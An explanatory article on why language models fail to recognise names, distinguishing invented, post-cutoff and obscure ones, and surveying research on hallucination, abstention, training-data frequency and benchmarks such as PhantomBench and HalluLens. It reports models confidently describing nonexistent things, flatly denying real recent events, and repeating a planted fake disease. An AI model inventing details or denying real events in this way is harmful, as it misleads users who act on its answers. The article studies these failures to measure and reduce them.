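# Unknown names: how a language model can tell the nonexistent, the too recent and the obscure apart

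## Why might a model not know a name, and why does the cause matter?

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting which text is likely to come next. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, which is the source of anything it can state about a person, a shop or a novel without looking it up. When a model has no useful information about a name, there is usually one of three causes: nothing has that name, the person or thing it refers to appeared after the developers stopped collecting text, or the text they collected contained too little about it for the model to learn anything useful.

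Suppose a user asks about three names, and the model's training text ends in early 2025. The first is Storyhouse, a made-up Hong Kong bookshop that Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use as an example in *HalluLens*, a set of tests for language models. The second is copper horse armor, a real item in the video game *Minecraft*. The game's wiki had no page on it until 29 July 2025, according to *DeclineCraft* (2026), a collection of test questions about the game. The third is icourse.club, a real website where students review university courses. Many students use it, but Li and Shi (2026) report in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* that most of the models they asked could give no specific information about it.

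In all three cases the model has no facts to draw on, but it can still write an answer. The words "bookshop" and "Hong Kong" are enough to make a paragraph about shelves of novels a likely continuation, and in the *HalluLens* example the model praises the shop's collection. For the armor, the model could give a specific number, since leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor each have a known number of armor points and any of those would look plausible.

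A model that holds back from guessing still has to reply, and the best reply depends on why it doesn't know the name. "There is no such thing" is right about Storyhouse but wrong about the armor and the website. "It may be newer than my training data" fits only the armor. "I don't know anything about it" is true of all three, but it doesn't help the user decide whether to look further.

### Some terms

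An *entity* is a particular person, place, organisation, work, product or event that a name refers to. Storyhouse is an *invented name*, a name that no real entity has, no matter who made it up. Copper horse armor is a *recent name* for the model in the example, because the item appeared after the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. icourse.club is an *obscure name*, because the site is older than the cutoff but the model learned little or nothing about it.

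Obscure names come from the *long tail*, the many entities that are each mentioned only a few times in the training data. Outside researchers can rarely count those mentions, so they use substitute measures. *TailNLG* (2026), a test of how well models turn facts about rare entities into sentences, counts the statements about an entity in Wikidata, the free database linked to Wikipedia. Within each category, it treats every entity as long-tail except the fifth that account for 80% of all statements. This rule is workable, but it measures how much Wikidata's editors recorded about an entity, which may differ from how often the entity appeared in a model's training data.

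A *false premise* is something untrue that a question takes for granted. "Who founded Storyhouse?" has one because it assumes Storyhouse exists. "How many armor points does copper horse armor give?" has a true premise, even though a model trained in early 2025 cannot confirm it from memory.

A *hallucination* is a fluent statement that neither the training data nor the user's input supports, such as the praise for Storyhouse's novels. *Abstention* is any reply that withholds the requested fact. In *Know Your Limits*, their survey of abstention research, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) count both refuting the question and admitting a lack of knowledge as abstention, and they add a category of partial abstention for replies that decline to answer and then guess anyway. For unknown names, the first two should be kept separate, because a model can be right that it doesn't know of a shop in Hong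 Kong and still be wrong to say that no such shop exists.

### How to check each cause

Finding out why a model doesn't know a name means checking whether the thing exists, when it appeared, and how well the training data covers it. The 3,000 test questions in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) give an idea of what this involves. Three of the four groups of questions deal with fabricated entities, events after the cutoff and very obscure facts, while the fourth removes a detail from a supplied document. For each fabricated entity, the researchers recorded the checks that failed to find it. For each late event, they recorded when the claim became true separately from the article's date, because an article from 2026 may well describe something from 1990. For each obscure fact, they kept a source that backs the answer.

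Failing to find a name in a reference work doesn't prove that the thing it names doesn't exist. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a large database of entities extracted from a language model. The researchers looked up a random 1,000 of these entities in Wikidata and failed to find 36.8%. They took this as a sign that the model covers real things that Wikidata's editors hadn't reached, but some of the missing entities could equally be things the model made up. Wikidata would have no entry in either case.

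Testers mostly avoid this problem by inventing the names. *PhantomBench* (2026), for example, splices "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaces "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with the new word to make "entermolecule chemistry", which sounds like a field of study but doesn't exist.

Whether a name is recent depends on both when the entity appeared and the model's knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's reference page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of June 2026 for that model and February 2025 for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Copper horse armor appeared between those dates, so its name is recent for Claude Haiku 4.5 but not for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic defines this cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and lists it separately from the date when the training data end. The cutoff is June 2026 for all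 four of the latest models in Anthropic's *Models overview*, so a product launched that September is a recent name for all of them.

A model's cutoff date can be uncertain. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) distinguishes the cutoff the developer publishes, the cutoff the model gives when asked, the point at which its claims to know things become less frequent, and the point at which its accuracy on dated facts drops. These dates may differ. Sometimes there is no published cutoff. Şenol and colleagues found none for DeepSeek V4, so they used 31 January 2026 as a cautious upper limit.

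Obscurity is the hardest of the three causes to confirm from outside the model, because it depends on what the model learned from training text that few people can inspect. Şenol and colleagues expect a model to have difficulty with their obscure questions, but they do not assume that it will fail. An obscure name can still belong to something important. Li and Shi describe tuixue.online, a site that monitored US visa appointments and had a peak audience of nearly a million, but that many models did not recognise. They attribute this to people telling each other what the site did but seldom writing down its name.

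Which model the user asks affects whether a name is too recent or too obscure, but not whether it is invented.

### Names with more than one cause, or none

A name can be both recent and obscure. Most new things never become famous, so a model with a later training cutoff may still not know a name that is recent now. Li and Shi studied two groups of little-known authors and found that models trained after the authors' work came out improved less on those names than on a stable comparison set. When a model's answer attributes such a gap to its cutoff, the name may indeed be newer than the cutoff, but obscurity may be the reason the model doesn't know it.

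A model may also not know a name for reasons that have little to do with the entity. A misspelled name strictly refers to nothing, but the user means something real, so saying that it doesn't exist would be correct but unhelpful. A renamed entity may be very well known under its old name. For example, a model trained before July 2023 would have read a great deal about Twitter and nothing about a social network called X. Private names, such as those of a user's landlord or a project inside a company, refer to real things that may be decades old, but no public text mentions them. Searching won't help with these, and the user is the only available source.

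A model can know a lot about a fictional character even though no real person bears the name. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) inserts names from a set of questions about fictional universes into ordinary factual questions and treats them as nonexistent, which is reasonable for that purpose. But a user who asks where Sherlock Holmes lived wants "221B Baker Street", and that is a good answer as long as the reply treats Holmes as a character.

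A shared name can hide a gap in a model's knowledge. A question about a little-known Wei Zhang can produce a fluent biography of a better-known one, so Li and Shi attach a short description to each name, such as the person's post and field. *Beyond Questions* (2026), a test built from Wikipedia titles, leaves such names out. It skips pages that list several things with one name, then has a language model rate how unambiguous each remaining title is and drops those with low scores. This keeps the measurement clean but excludes a source of confusion that real users encounter.

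Finally, published sources can come to mention an invented name. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a condition called bixonimania and planted it in blog posts and preprints, which are papers that go online without review. The supposed lead author worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city, and the text said that the whole paper was fiction. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes how a chatbot would suggest bixonimania once the user had ruled out more likely conditions. *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the systems that repeated the claim. A peer-reviewed paper in the journal *Cureus* then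 cited the fake preprints as genuine, and the journal later retracted it, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. Anyone who searches for mentions of the disease will now find them, even though it still doesn't exist.

### Outdated answers and invented answers

An answer can be false without being a hallucination. Bang and colleagues call an answer a factual error if it conflicts with real-world facts, and a hallucination if it conflicts with the model's training data or the text it was given.

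Bang and colleagues give the example of a question about the latest Summer Olympics. A model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that the games took place in Tokyo in 2021. By December 2024 this was wrong, because Paris had hosted the games that summer. They class the answer as a factual error, not a hallucination, because it repeats what the training data supported. The description of Storyhouse was a hallucination because it had no support anywhere. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 games in Cape Town and asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the input.

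The two errors need different fixes. Teaching a model to abstain when it is unsure prevents hallucinations but does not give it new knowledge. Supplying newer documents corrects the Olympics answer, but would help much less with Storyhouse because there are no documents about it to supply.

Bixonimania is an awkward case for the definition. Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. A model that learned about the disease from the fake papers and repeats their claims is therefore making a factual error, not hallucinating, even though the disease does not exist. That seems right, since the fault lies in the training data. But it makes errors about obscure names hard to classify in practice. When a model gives a wrong birthplace for a minor poet, an outsider usually cannot tell whether it made the detail up or learned it from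 a careless web page. Partly for this reason, *HalluLens* tests gaps in knowledge with things that do not exist. Training sets differ between models, but none should contain facts about an invented shop.

### What the mistakes cost

The harm depends on which cause the reply gets wrong.

| Mistake | What the name really is | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Describing it as real | Invented | The user acts on made-up facts, for instance by worrying about a disease that nobody has. Anyone who republishes the description gives the next reader a source. |
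| Suggesting that it is probably just new | Invented | The user goes on believing in it and waits for better information. |
| Denying that it exists | Recent | The user distrusts accurate news and the people who passed it on. |
| Denying that it exists | Obscure | A real person, business or work looks like a fake, and its owner may never learn why. |
| Calling it new | Obscure, but old | The user gets its age wrong and searches recent news when the useful records are older. |
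| Giving the facts of a neighbour or namesake | Recent, obscure or shared | The answer is specific and plausible, so the user has little reason to check it. With people, it can pin one person's history on another. |

A model that denies a real event can give a user a reason to drop a true belief, even though the denial invents no details. Soon after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, examines the replies. ChatGPT's began "That didn't happen." Perplexity's rejected the premise of the question and added that any such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". The article attributes such replies mainly to the products' failure to run a web search, and raises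 the concern that they persuade people that someone has manipulated them.

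## How often must a name appear in training before a model knows it?

There is no fixed number of mentions after which a model can answer questions about a name correctly. Accuracy rises gradually as the name becomes more common in the training text, and larger models need fewer mentions. Accuracy also depends heavily on what the user asks, because the training text may mention a footballer ten thousand times but give the footballer's birthplace only twice.

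### Ways of counting

The most direct way to count how often a name appears is to search the training text for it. Few developers release that text, and a string search can miscount mentions of an entity. "Munich" can mean the city or a 2005 film, and some pages about the city call it "München". GPTKB 2.0, the database described in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, has 309 separate entities labelled "Faculty of Law". Programs called entity linkers try to identify the entity each mention refers to. In tests with *LMEnt* (2025), a set of models trained on Wikipedia text with marked entity mentions, searching by entity retrieved passages better than string matching did.

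Many documents can mention a name without containing the fact a user wants. For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues therefore counted the documents that mention both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Identifying the entities in 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. The researchers then read one counted document for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% or so were irrelevant. Among pairs of entities that shared fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of the two no longer correlated with accuracy.

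Most studies use a substitute that is easier to measure than a name's frequency in the training data. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used monthly Wikipedia page views, partly because OpenAI had not released the training data of GPT-3, one of the models they tested. Page views measure how often people read about something, which can differ from how often they write about it. Other researchers count an entity's statements in Wikidata, but many Wikidata records follow a template, especially those for publications, so an entity can have a high count even if nobody discusses it. Citation counts have a similar problem. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that the same model could respond entirely differently when asked about two researchers with similar citation counts. Models reliably recognised people whose work had broad impact,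 but often failed to recognise those whose citations were spread over many incremental papers.

The choice of measure also changes the size of the long tail. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) ranked entities by popularity and divided the list into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. When they measured the popularity of film and television titles by IMDb votes, the head held 767 titles and the tail held 99.94% of all titles. For entities in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, they used the amount of recorded information instead, and the tail held 83%.

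*TailNLG* notes that no definition of a long-tail entity is widely accepted. It uses the 80% rule from the previous section and narrows the tail further by choosing entities with a Wikipedia page in only one of its three languages. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, define the tail more broadly to include knowledge that depends on time, so it covers some recent names as well as obscure ones. Two results about "the long tail" may therefore concern quite different entities.

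### What the first studies found

Kandpal and colleagues tested models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two large sets of factual questions. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about ten relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on rare facts because they have seen fewer relevant documents or because the questions are harder. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents. It did about as badly as the first on questions that had few, because the first model had rarely learned those answers. This is good evidence that training on the relevant documents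 improves accuracy, although removing them took out about 30% of the training text. People who could read the relevant passage did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare questions were not harder in themselves.

Mallen and colleagues tested ten models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions they wrote covering 16 kinds of fact. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and a version of GPT-3 scored 19%. Even those scores include some guesswork. A person's name often suggests a nationality, and a model that answers "red" to every question about colour will sometimes be right. The link between popularity and accuracy was weak for facts that can be guessed this way, such as country or sport, and stronger for facts such as a book's author or a film's director.

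*Head-to-Tail* let models answer "unsure", so the results on its 18,171 questions also distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Sun and colleagues left out very new films, books and papers, so few recent names are miscounted as obscure.

| Model and group of entities | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% |
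| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Both models knew less about the tail, but GPT-4 abstained much more often there, while Llama 2's drop in correct answers was mostly matched by a rise in wrong ones. Frequency therefore helps to predict whether a model knows something, but not whether it will abstain or answer wrongly when it doesn't. A model can also confuse an obscure work with a better-known one of the same name. When Sun and colleagues asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, the correct answer was Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, whose novel of that title is more famous.

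### What size and reasoning have changed

Early studies disagreed about how much larger models would help with rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found almost no gain on unpopular entities. Kandpal and colleagues found a steady but very slow gain on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who had the text in front of them. More web text would not help much either, since facts that were rare in one of the study's five text collections were usually rare in the others.

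Later measurements mostly support a slow, steady gain. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from subjects with millions of publications to some with fewer than 50. They checked the references against library databases and gave each a score for accuracy. For the 16 models in their main analysis, this formula accounts for 60% of the variation in the scores:

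quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted α, β and γ to the data. Because the two logarithms add, a larger model can make up for a rarer topic. On the steep part of the curve, ten times as many publications raised the score by about 0.08, while ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in the Llama family.

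Smith and colleagues suggest that a network stores more concepts than it can store separately, so the concepts interfere with each other. In their account, repetition strengthens a concept's signal, and a larger network has less interference. The data fit this account but don't prove it. S is also a rough measure, because additional publications on a topic add new facts to remember as well as repeating old ones.

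Li found a similar pattern with 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models did not measurably outperform older ones of the same size. A model can get better at reasoning without more parameters, but it has to store facts like the year a small museum opened because it cannot deduce them. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the subfield of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and one of their real works or affiliations.

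The results in *LMEnt* look closer to those of Mallen and colleagues. Increasing the size of its small models helped with facts whose two entities appeared together in at least 100 passages, but did little for rarer facts. These findings are compatible if each increase in size lets a model learn only slightly rarer facts than before, because a test would then have to include those facts to detect any gain.

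A strong model may have stored a fact and still fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the missing detail and having it fill in the rest, and whether it could recall the fact by asking ordinary questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without reasoning first, however, it could recall only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages, against 84.6% from the most-viewed.

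By reasoning before they answered, models designed to do so recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. They recovered far fewer of the facts they had not stored. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. This weakens the older view that models have never learned rare facts, at least for things with a Wikipedia article. It provides little evidence about a website like icourse.club, and Calderon and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other sources.

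Popularity still affects recent models' performance, though not always in the same way. *ShadowBench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify entities whose names are hidden, found that frontier models did better on popular entities in every category. Reasoning helped because models could first write out the hidden name. *Beyond Questions* divided entities into three groups by their number of Wikidata statements. GPT-5.4 produced 34% of the expected facts about the least popular group and 47% about the most popular, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. Llama 4 Scout produced about 9% of the expected facts in all three groups.

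Reasoning can also make an answer less complete. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on little-known facts for which sources give different accounts. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters recalled all the accounts 5.48% of the time on average, and the best model with more than a trillion did so 52.38% of the time. Reasoning improved some models, but it sometimes led a model to treat one account as the consensus and leave out the other.

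### Estimating frequency from inside a model

If frequency in the training text leaves a trace in a model, researchers might be able to estimate that frequency without access to the text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for such a trace in how models store relations such as "plays the instrument". For some relations, a single linear formula converts the model's internal representation of almost any subject, such as Miles Davis, into its representation of the right answer, "trumpet".

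They found that such a formula works well once a relation's subjects and answers appear together often enough, on average about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter whether the model reached that count early or late in training. These counts are the closest this research comes to a fixed threshold, but they describe how a model stores a relation, and a model can answer correctly with far fewer. After seeing a few examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average.

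Merullo and colleagues then trained a program to estimate frequency from these measurements. About 70% of the time, its estimate of how often an answer had appeared in training was within a factor of ten. It barely beat a simple average when estimating how often subject and answer had appeared together, the count that matters more for knowing a fact. Its estimates were also erratic. Princess Diana was mentioned 27,094 times, but the program estimated 5,826 mentions when working from Prince William and 131 when working from Prince Harry. The method could help show which subjects a model's training covered, but it is too rough to determine whether a particular person appeared in the training data.

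### What facts seen once reveal about facts never seen

Training text can also be used to estimate how much it leaves out. Suppose it consists of N statements drawn independently from a fixed source. If one of them is picked at random, it is new compared with the rest only if it occurs exactly once in the whole collection. The chance of picking such a statement is the number of statements that occur once, divided by N. This fraction also estimates the chance that the next statement from the source will be new, because the only difference is that the next statement has N predecessors instead of N − 1.

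The algebra gives the same answer. If statement i has probability pᵢ, it is missing from all N draws with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ, so the expected chance that the next draw is new is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ.

Statement i occurs exactly once with probability Npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding these up and dividing by N gives the expected share of statements that occur once:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹.

The two sums differ by at most 1/N. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the *missing mass*, the total probability of everything that the source could produce but has not produced yet.

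*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) connects the missing mass to false statements. Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. Their result applies to calibrated models. A model is calibrated if the claims it generates with a given probability appear in real text about that often on average. Such a model has to give unseen claims roughly the total probability that they have in real text. Its training doesn't distinguish the true unseen claims from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods. The rate of hallucination is therefore at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper in the same framework, separates the missing mass, which depends on the source and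 the training text, from the rate of hallucination, which depends on the model.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to questions and to answers of "I don't know". Their example is birthdays: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a *base model*, one that has had no training beyond predicting text, should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With at least 99% probability, their theorem gives

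error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share seen once, E is the number of possible wrong answers and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

Suppose the training text has 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them about people whose birthday appears only once. Then s is 0.20 and E is 364, since every date but one is wrong. The second term subtracts about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so a calibrated model gets at least 18% wrong. With only a million statements and the same s, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to the minimum, getting no more than about 20.1% wrong in the larger example.

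In this example, the theorem's 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 80 million statements covered 2 million well-known people, with 40 mentions each, 20 million of the 22 million people, or 91%, would appear only once. The predicted errors don't have to involve those 20 million people. The number of people who appear once indicates how many others are missing from the training data, and the bound concerns questions about people whose birthdays never appeared. It would therefore still hold if a model memorised all 22 million birthdays.

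The result assumes that the training statements are true and independent, that the questions come from the same source as the training text, and that each birthday is equally likely to be any date and can be written in only one way. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, as models trained to predict text tend to be. Mistakes in the text, or questions from a different source, would probably raise the error rate. The bound doesn't apply to a model that gives up calibration and answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to teach this because most tests reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3, which had received such training, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

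### Why the estimate leaves out recent and invented names

The missing mass covers things that the source could have produced during training but didn't. An obscure name fits this description, such as the name of someone whose birthday appeared in one local newspaper that the developers never collected.

A recent name is different because what people write about has changed since the training data was collected. Before anyone had announced copper horse armor, the chance that a text would mention it was practically zero, and no count of one-off facts in older text could have predicted that later texts would. Kalai and Vempala explicitly assume an unchanging world and treat outdated training data as a separate cause of errors, and Kalai and colleagues likewise list questions that differ from the training text separately. Recent names are harder to distinguish from rare ones just before the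 cutoff. A paper published on the last day of data collection may have only one mention, so the estimate treats it like any other rare item, even though it may have hundreds of mentions a month later.

An invented name such as Storyhouse was never in the source, so collecting more text would shrink the missing mass without making the shop any more likely to appear. The theorem about birthdays doesn't cover invented names, because it assumes that every question has a correct answer. Kalai and Vempala attribute errors on prompts such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" to the prompt, not to rare facts. How often invented names come up depends on what users type, so it can't be estimated from the training text.

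### Rare names and reference works

Low frequency also makes it harder to check whether a name is real. In GPTKB 2.0, a knowledge base extracted from GPT-5.1, 36.8% of sampled entities were missing from Wikidata. Web searches confirmed that 90.5% of these were real, suggested that another 4.9% were plausible, and found no support for 4.6%. Treating absence from Wikidata as proof of nonexistence would have been wrong for at least nine in ten of them.

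Most of the missing entities were also rare in GPTKB 2.0, where 62.5% of them occurred only once, compared with 55.6% of all entities. Absence was slightly informative, since the researchers failed to find support for only 2% of a separate sample from the whole database. But GPT-5.1 had produced all these names itself, along with descriptions that helped the researchers search. The share of invented names could be much higher among those that users type and a model doesn't recognise, so the 90.5% can't be applied to them.

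## What do models do when asked about invented names?

Models often describe things that do not exist. How often depends on the model, how the tester made up the name, and how the question is worded. Most tests count any specific information about the named thing as a hallucination, because no such thing exists. The tester therefore needs only names that are certain to be unused, not an answer key.

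### How testers make up names

Early tests used names that resembled nothing in particular. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, put words from an online fantasy-name generator into ordinary questions, such as "What is the capital city of Eprurg?" Their test set, UnknownBench, has 2,078 of these questions and 2,072 that use the same templates with real names. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, answered that humans are the main predators of an animal called Ruksoup and hunt it for its meat. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024), in *HypoTermQA*, used language models to invent the terms and to detect hallucinations in the answers. The leading models of the time scored between 3% and 11%, and the checking models were wrong about 6% of the time.

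Later tests mostly build names from pieces of real ones, which makes them harder to dismiss. In the MixedEntities part of HalluLens, a set of tests by Bang and colleagues, a program swaps words among real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make names like *Penapis lusitanica*. It then checks that each new name isn't in the source database. It makes 2,000 names of each kind.

Another part of HalluLens, GeneratedEntities, has language models invent names for businesses, events and products, including Storyhouse, the Hong Kong bookshop. How likely a model is to treat a name as real depends partly on which model invented it, so two models propose names and a third combines them. The researchers then search the web to confirm that nothing has the name. Both parts produce new names for every evaluation, so a developer can't train a model on the test in advance.

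*PhantomBench* is much larger, with 62,411 names. Of these, 36,901 are terms, such as names of diseases or scientific concepts, and 25,510 are names of particular events, places and works. To make a term, a program takes a real one of up to four words and replaces half of it, either with words from other terms or with blends like "entermolecule". It cuts the words for these blends at common prefixes and suffixes, so the results still look familiar. To name an event, place or work, it finds a short pattern that recurs within a category, such as "Battle for" among historical events, and attaches a rarer phrase from the same category, producing names like "Battle for Wagner".

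The program then searches for each name, capitalised four ways, in Dolma, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, books, code and encyclopedias. It discards any name it finds.

Two people rated samples of the results for plausibility and specificity on a five-point scale. The invented terms scored about as well as rare real terms on both. The invented entities, such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital", were roughly as plausible as real ones but less specific, with an average specificity of 2.64 against 3.62.

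### Asking what something is, and asking whether it exists

PhantomBench puts every name into four kinds of question. One asks whether the name refers to anything, such as "Is there anything called X?" The other three ask about meaning, date and place, such as "Where did X take place?", and presuppose that X is real. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judges whether each reply abstains, and the hallucination rate is the share of replies that don't. On a sample of 120 replies, Gemini agreed with human annotators at least as well as any one of them agreed with the rest.

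Six popular open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters each, had an average hallucination rate of 16.2% on existence questions and 33.4% on meaning questions. The individual models' figures average about 22% for dates and 29% for places. These averages give each of the 17 categories equal weight, so 300 invented natural disasters count for as much as 28,347 invented medical terms. Gemma 3 12B treated 46.5% of the names as real when asked whether they existed, and explained 86.7% of them when asked what they meant. Without it, the averages for existence and meaning questions fall to about 10% and 23%, so the gap between them doesn't depend on one model.

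So the same model will often doubt a name when the question suggests it might be made up, but explain it when the question assumes it is real. This is unfortunate because people who come across an unfamiliar term usually ask what it means.

Presupposition is only part of the explanation. Date and place questions also presuppose that the thing exists, yet on average they led to fewer hallucinations than meaning questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave a date for only 1.4% of the names, even though it accepted 10% of them as real when asked directly. PhantomBench suggests that date and place questions leave less room for a plausible answer than meaning questions do. Questions about a term's origin, uses or related concepts are similarly open-ended, and models hallucinated more on those too.

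An invented name can also suggest a meaning. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, so a doctor who had never seen the phrase would probably also guess that it means skin inflammation caused by levamisole. Nothing in the phrase would help anyone guess a date. Some hallucinations on meaning questions may therefore be reasonable interpretations that the model stated too confidently. The researchers partly allow for this by instructing the judge to count a reply with enough caveats as abstention.

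### Larger models and reasoning models

The researchers tested more models on two smaller sets, one with 1,060 terms and one with 1,200 entities. The table shows how often some of these models treated an invented name as real.

| Model | Terms, existence | Terms, meaning | Entities, existence | Entities, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 8.0% | 23.9% |
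| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 15.2% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 29.3% | 28.6% |

Larger models didn't always hallucinate less. Averaged over both sets and all four kinds of question, the hallucination rate of the Qwen 3 models fell from 21% at 1.7 billion parameters to 7% at 14 billion, then rose to 18% at 32 billion. Llama 3 went from 8% to 22% between its 8-billion and 70-billion versions. HalluLens shows a similar rise for Llama 3.1, from 13% to 24%, but its largest version, with 405 billion parameters, had the lowest rate of all the models tested, at 7%. The rise between the two smaller versions is therefore probably real, but it doesn't continue indefinitely. One possible reason is that a larger model has more related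 facts to build an answer from, and only some developers train it well enough to decline to answer.

The reasoning models in the table show the effect of presupposition most clearly. GPT-OSS 20B accepted under 5% of names when asked whether they existed but explained more than half when asked what they were. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable questions, training models to reason made them abstain less. PhantomBench doesn't show whether reasoning training causes this gap, because it doesn't test the same models without that training.

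The results also can't show whether more reasoning helps. GPT-OSS hallucinated less at its medium setting than at its low one, but at medium it often ran out of space before it reached an answer. On questions about where a term came from, its hallucination rate fell from 72.7% at low to 43.9% at medium, but it finished only 25% of those replies at medium, compared with nearly all at low. The researchers scored only the finished replies, and the questions a model can finish quickly may well differ from the rest.

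Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception to the main pattern. It did far better when asked whether an invented term existed than when asked what the term meant, but with invented entities it did about equally badly on both questions. Asking directly whether a festival or an election had happened therefore did not reduce its errors.

Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model it came from. BioMistral did worse than its general counterpart, at 76% compared with 67%. SaulLM, a legal model, also did worse, hallucinating on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model.

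### Which names models accept most often

Every HalluLens prompt assumes that the named thing exists, for example by asking the model to describe it, so the results depend more on the names. All 13 models accepted the recombined names in MixedEntities more often than the brainstormed ones in GeneratedEntities. GPT-4o described 66% of the recombined species and medicines as if they were real, but 19% of the brainstormed businesses, events and products.

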